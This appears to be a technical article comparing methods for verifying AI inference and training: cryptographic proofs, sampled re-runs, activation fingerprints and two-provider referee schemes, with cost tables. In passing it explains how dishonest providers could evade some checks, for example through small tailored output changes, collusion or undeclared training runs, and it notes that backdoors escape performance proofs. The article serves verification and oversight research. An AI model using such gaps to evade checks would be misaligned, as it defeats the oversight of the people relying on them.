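Re-running a random sample of segments takes a small fraction of the original work, but it usually misses a single false segment. A succinct proof is a short cryptographic certificate that a computation followed its stated rules. It is near-sound because a false claim passes with a probability that cryptographers treat as negligible, however little of the computation is false. Most of the work falls on the prover, who typically has to do thousands of times as much as the computation itself takes.

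### How one false step spoils the whole encoding

Suppose a computation starts at 3 and adds 2 twice, so the correct record is 3, 5, 7. A cheater who wants the output to be 8 submits 3, 5, 8. A verifier that checks one of the two steps at random has a 1 in 2 chance of finding the false one. If the computation had 1,000 steps and only one were false, that chance would be 1 in 1,000.

A succinct proof avoids this by encoding the record as a polynomial. Exactly one polynomial of degree 2 or less passes through three given points, so the values at x = 0, 1 and 2 determine all the others. The prover calculates modulo a prime, so there are finitely many points. With the prime 97, the honest record becomes f(x) = 3 + 2x and the false one becomes 3 + 2x + x(x − 1)/2. The records differ in one of three places, but the polynomials differ at 95 of 97 points, because x(x − 1)/2 is zero only at 0 and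 1.

The verifier has no honest record to compare with, so it tests the rule instead. If each value is the previous one plus 2, then f(x + 1) − f(x) − 2 is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, which makes it a multiple of x(x − 1). The check runs as follows:

1. The prover commits to f and to another polynomial, Q, and claims that f(x + 1) − f(x) − 2 = Q(x)·x(x − 1). The commitments are short, limit the degree of each polynomial, and let the prover reveal single values later.
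2. The verifier picks a random point.
3. The prover reveals the values of f and Q that the equation needs at that point, with evidence that they match the commitments.
4. The verifier checks the equation. It also checks that f gives the agreed input and the claimed output.

If either step of the computation is false, the left side of the equation is non-zero at 0 or at 1, where the right side is always zero. The two sides are then different polynomials of degree at most 2. They agree at no more than two points, so the cheater escapes detection with probability at most 2/97.

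*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses checks of this form with a 254-bit prime. By the same reasoning, a cheat in a record of a million values would escape with a probability of about a million in 2²⁵⁴, or roughly 2⁻²³⁴.

Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, plus some functions that are hard to write as polynomials. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) checks whole matrices at a random point instead of element by element. For the other functions, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

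In many of these systems, a hash of the commitments supplies the random point, so the verifier doesn't have to be online. A cheater can then change its commitments slightly and try again in private, as many times as it can compute hashes. If the escape probability were 1/1,000, it would need about a thousand attempts on average to succeed. With an escape probability of 2⁻²³⁴, 2⁸⁰ attempts would give it only a 2⁻¹⁵⁴ chance of success. A garbler, by contrast, has to make every attempt in front of the evaluator, so a much higher escape probability can still deter it.

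Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that proving a computation typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as running it, because the prover has to perform cryptographic operations for every elementary step.

### The price of proving an answer

Researchers often test proof systems on GPT-2, an early language model whose smallest version has about 120 million weights. Chen and colleagues needed 599 seconds to prove one inference on a large server, where an earlier system took 3,601 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens with a system called DeepProve, and 526 seconds for a larger version of GPT-2. Benno and colleagues took 38 seconds on a laptop. A proof for a small model can now take less than a minute, but the inputs and hardware differ, so these figures can't be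 used to rank the systems.

Larger models take longer. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) gives about 15 minutes for zkLLM, a 2024 system that runs on GPUs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figures relative to model size in *zkLLMPoT*. They measured a model's separate operations on synthetic data and added up the times.

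| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch, 64-thread server | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 2 tokens | 1,398 s | 63 s | 6.5 MB |
| ZKTorch, 64-thread server | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 token | 2,646 s | 100 s | 22.9 MB |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | 1 token | 150 s | – | – |
| zkLLM, GPU | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | about 900 s | – | – |
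| zkLLMPoT, one A100 GPU | Four models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 512 tokens | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s | 17–20 MiB |
| zkLLMPoT, one A100 GPU | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 s | under 0.5 s | – |

Proving time per token ranges from about 0.08 seconds to 44 minutes. This range is partly due to GPUs and partly due to the length of the text. Some of the work depends on the size of the model, so a longer text spreads that work over more tokens. A provider can therefore save a lot of proving time by generating an answer normally and then proving the finished text in one pass. The proof has to cover the rule for choosing each token, or it would have the same loophole as a fingerprint.

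Most of these sources don't time the plain run on the same hardware, but its time can be roughly estimated. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. At 150 trillion operations a second, about half of an A100's maximum, one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 512 tokens takes 0.09 seconds. Liang and colleagues' 131 seconds is about 1,500 times as long. For their smaller models the factor is between 4,000 and 7,000, and for zkLLM it is about 2,500. *Towards Secure and Private AI* puts plain inference at under 0.1 seconds per token, so ZKTorch's proof for Llama 2 would take more than 26,000 times as long.

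Checking a ZKTorch proof takes 100 seconds, which is also far longer than plain inference. Anyone who has the weights would do better to run the model again, but the proof is useful to people who aren't allowed to see them.

Work on the largest models is at an earlier stage. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies its method to DeepSeek-V3 on CPUs. One component needs 24 proofs, which take about 27 minutes each. The paper doesn't test its prediction that GPUs would make the method faster by several orders of magnitude.

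Proof systems also change the model slightly, because they work with whole numbers instead of fractions. In ZKTorch, this lowered the accuracy of an image classifier from 76.5% to 76.0%. Benno and colleagues also shrink the inputs to some functions by a factor of four to keep their tables small, which makes the results approximate. The proof covers this converted model, so a provider has to serve it to customers too. If the provider serves the original model instead, some of its answers may differ from the ones it can prove.

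### Proving how a model was trained

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and much of it is random. A proof of one training step has to cover the model's output, the calculation of how to adjust each weight, and the adjustment itself.

Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), this was 24 times as fast as a general-purpose method. The final proof is 1.63 MB, and a verifier can check it in 0.13 seconds however many steps it covers. The prover must still prove each step, so 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

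If the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, one training step for a model the size of Open-1B would take about 39 hours. Language models also train on far larger batches, so the actual time would be longer.

Published proving times for another system, zkDL, differ. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million weights, while *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds. A GPU would need around a millisecond or less to run a step of that size without a proof, so even the lower figure could be a thousand times as long. These proofs can hide the data and the weights, but not the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which procedure to check.

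Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something easier, namely how well the finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token, and an acceptable range of scores.
2. The trainer commits to the weights. For models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights, this takes 138–206 seconds, once per model.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The trainer proves the score that the committed model gets on those texts.

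The trainer has to commit before it sees the texts, for the same reason a garbler has to commit before the evaluator picks the check copies. Liang and colleagues calculate a security level of about 127 bits, meaning a false score has a negligible chance of passing. The work required doesn't depend on how long the training took.

However, the proof covers only the model's score on the chosen texts. A model trained on forbidden data can still score well, and a backdoor doesn't affect the score unless one of the texts contains its trigger. The auditor can be nearly certain about this sample of the model's behaviour, but has to judge separately how well it represents the rest.

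### The price of cheap checks

The cost of re-running part of a training run is simply the share that the verifier repeats, provided that it tolerates small numerical differences. Exact comparison costs more, because both sides have to use slower software. *Verde* measures this for RepOps, its library of reproducible operations:

| Model and GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|
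| Llama, 1 billion weights, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights, A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |

These tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. Developers usually train large models with shorter numbers on many GPUs, so switching to this version of RepOps would add more overhead than the table shows. *Verde* also describes an alternative that calculates with extra digits and records how the trainer rounded certain results. This adds 20–40% to the training time for GPT-2, but produces 18 MB of rounding records per step, or 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps.

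For inference, fingerprints of a model's internal values add much less overhead. Ong and colleagues' fingerprints take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. Checking a finished text is faster than generating it, so checking every answer less than doubles the total work, but the verifier needs enough hardware to run the model.

Anchuri and colleagues wanted a check for customers who can't run the model themselves. The provider commits to the weights and to every value the network computed for one answer. In their first attempt, the verifier picked one of these values at random and recalculated it from the values that feed into it. This worked badly because the errors from using the wrong model usually appeared only in the later layers, and a random check often landed in an earlier one.

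Their final method checks a path through the whole network. The verifier picks a random output value, recalculates it from its inputs and the committed weights, then picks one of those inputs and does the same, until the path reaches the customer's original request. In their experiments, the method always caught a provider that used a model with very different behaviour. The prover's work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof.

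The guarantee is weaker, though, because a provider that makes small, deliberate changes to a language model's output is very unlikely to be caught. Anchuri and colleagues leave that problem open. The provider also has to reveal some of the real weights and internal values. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for repeated audits and for providers that would face heavy penalties if caught.

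### Two providers and a referee

A client can also pay two providers to do the same job and compare their results. If the results match, the client accepts them. If they don't, at least one provider is wrong, and the client needs a way to tell which without repeating the job. *Verde* narrows the disagreement down until a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, can settle it:

1. Each provider sends the referee hashes of its checkpoints, for example 20 spread evenly over the run. The referee finds the first one that differs.
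2. The providers re-run only the stretch before that checkpoint, and save 20 new checkpoints within it. They repeat this until they have found the first training step on which they disagree. With 20 checkpoints each time, three rounds are enough for a run of 8,000 steps.
3. Each provider sends a hash for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. Each hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs.
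4. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the providers disagree about which operation it should be, the referee consults the client's specification. If they disagree about its input, the referee checks where the input came from. If they disagree only about its output, the referee runs that one operation.

With 20 checkpoints per round, each provider repeats at most 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … of the run, which adds up to 1/19, or 5.3%. Saving 100 checkpoints lowers this to about 1%, but raises storage for an 8-billion-weight model from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

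The dispute therefore adds little work, and nearly all the computation comes from running the job twice. Honest providers must also get exactly the same results, so both have to use software such as RepOps. With the A100 figures above for training and fine-tuning, the total is 3.3 to 4.5 times the plain run.

This method catches even a single false step if one provider is honest. If both are dishonest and submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they submit different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. Two companies that rent the same data centre could also make the same error without planning to. The detection probability therefore depends on how independent the providers are, and extra computing can't make them more independent.

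### The prices side by side

The table compares the main options. The computation figures include the original run, so a run without checks is 1. The two rows for re-running segments assume that 44 out of 1,000 segments are re-run.

| Check | Detection probability | Total cost | Main assumption | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run segments, with a tolerance | 0.99 if 10% are false, 0.044 if one is | 1.04 | No useful cheat fits within the tolerance | Weights and data of the opened segments |
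| Re-run segments, exactly | Same | 1.7–2.4 | All the hardware follows the same arithmetic standard | Same |
| Two providers and a referee | 1 | 3.3–4.5 | At least one provider is honest | Everything, to both providers |
| Fingerprints of an answer | Near 1 for a wrong model, 0 if the right model processes the text afterwards | Under 2 | The provider doesn't use that loophole | The answer and prompt, plus the weights to the verifier |
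| Opened path through the network | High for a very different model, very low for tailored changes | Just over 1 | A different model leaves different values | Some weights and internal values |
| Proof of inference | Almost 1 | 1,500–26,000 or more | The cryptography is secure | The model's design and the result |
| Proof of training | Almost 1 | 1,000–10,000 or more | The cryptography is secure | The training procedure |

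The upper figure for training comes from *Verde*, which puts proofs at no less than four orders of magnitude above the plain computation.

### A training run that costs 100 units

Suppose a training run costs 100 units and consists of 1,000 equal segments of 0.1 units each. The next table shows what the checks would add. It uses the 67% overhead that *Verde* measured for exact training and assumes that proving a segment costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as running it.

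| Check | Added cost | ε, 100 false segments | ε, one false segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run 44 segments, with a tolerance | 4.4 | up to 0.99 | up to 0.044 |
| Re-run 44 segments, exactly | 74 | 0.99 | 0.044 |
| Re-run 990 segments, exactly | 232 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Use two providers and a referee | 234 | 1 if one is honest | 1 if one is honest |
| Prove 44 segments | 4,400–44,000 | 0.99 | 0.044 |
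| Prove the whole run | 100,000–1,000,000 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Making a check exact adds far more overhead than sampling does. An exact re-run of 44 segments takes 74 units, of which 67 come from the trainer's slower software and only 7 from the verifier's work. Exactness lets the verifier catch cheats that a tolerance would let through, such as a trainer stopping each segment a little early.

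Once the trainer has taken on the overhead of exactness, re-running more segments adds relatively little. Re-running 990 segments instead of 44 adds 158 units and raises the probability of catching a single false segment from 0.044 to 0.99. A client that wants this level of protection might as well hire another provider for the same price, if it can find one it trusts not to collude with the first.

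A full proof costs much more. If the training run cost $1 million, the proof would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. It would be worth buying only if an undetected cheat could do enormous damage. Suppose the client thinks there is a 1% chance that its two providers are colluding. A $1 billion proof then pays for itself only if the possible loss is above about $100 billion, or 100,000 times the price of the training run.

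### Proving only a random part

In a mixed design, the trainer would commit to all the segments, the verifier would pick some at random, and the trainer would prove those instead of opening them. This doesn't work well for the run above. Proving one segment takes 100 to 1,000 units, at least as much as the entire training run, and if the trainer falsified 10% of the segments, it catches the cheat only one time in ten. Proving 44 segments catches no more cheats than exactly re-running the same 44, because a proof improves the check of each segment but doesn't raise the chance of selecting a false one.

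For the extra money, the trainer keeps the weights and the data secret from the verifier. Anyone can check the proofs without a GPU. But the trainer also has to train in arithmetic that the proof system can reproduce exactly. If it trains with ordinary software and converts the numbers afterwards, the proved segment won't end at the weights it committed to.

The mixed design suits inference better, because a provider that secretly uses a different model falsifies every part of the computation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, with a proof of about 7 kilobytes or less per layer, and uses hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. The smallest GPT-2 has 14 parts, counting its 12 layers and the input and output stages.

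Suppose the provider commits to the values that pass between the 14 parts and then has to prove one part, chosen at random. If all the parts take equal work to prove, the proof takes a fourteenth of the work of proving them all and still exposes almost every provider that used a different model throughout. A provider that changed a single part would be caught only 7% of the time.

The verifier can also ask for proofs of only some answers. If a full proof takes 1,000 times as much work as running the model, proving one part of one answer in every hundred adds about 70% to the provider's total work. A provider that uses the wrong model for every answer then has a 99% chance of being caught within about 460 answers. Re-running one answer in a hundred gives the same chance of catching it and adds only about 1% more work, so proving a sample of answers, too, makes sense only if the weights have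 to stay secret.

Proofs could require much less computation in a dispute between two providers. Once the referee has found the first operation on which they disagree, the honest provider could prove that operation instead of sending its inputs to the referee. If the operation is a ten-millionth of the training run and proving it takes 10,000 times as much computation as running it, the proof takes 0.1 units. The disagreement determines which operation is proved, instead of random selection, so even a single false step leads to a proof. The client still has to pay for two full runs, and both providers still see the weights.

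### Computation that nobody declared

All of these checks start with something the trainer or provider has submitted, such as a log, a model or an answer, so none of them can find a training run that a company keeps secret. In the sampling formula, the verifier draws k segments from the N that the trainer committed to. A secret run's segments aren't among those N, so the probability of selecting any of them is zero, even if the verifier re-runs all N. Similarly, a succinct proof can establish that a model came from a declared run, but not that the company did no other training on the same chips.

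This gap doesn't matter for garbled circuits. A garbler can build as many secret circuits as it likes without harming the evaluator, because the evaluator relies only on the circuits it receives. A customer who buys a trained model or an answer is in a similar position. But a government that wants to limit how much AI training a company does, or what kind, needs to know about all of it. It would need evidence about the hardware, such as how many chips the company has, how much power they use and what they were doing.
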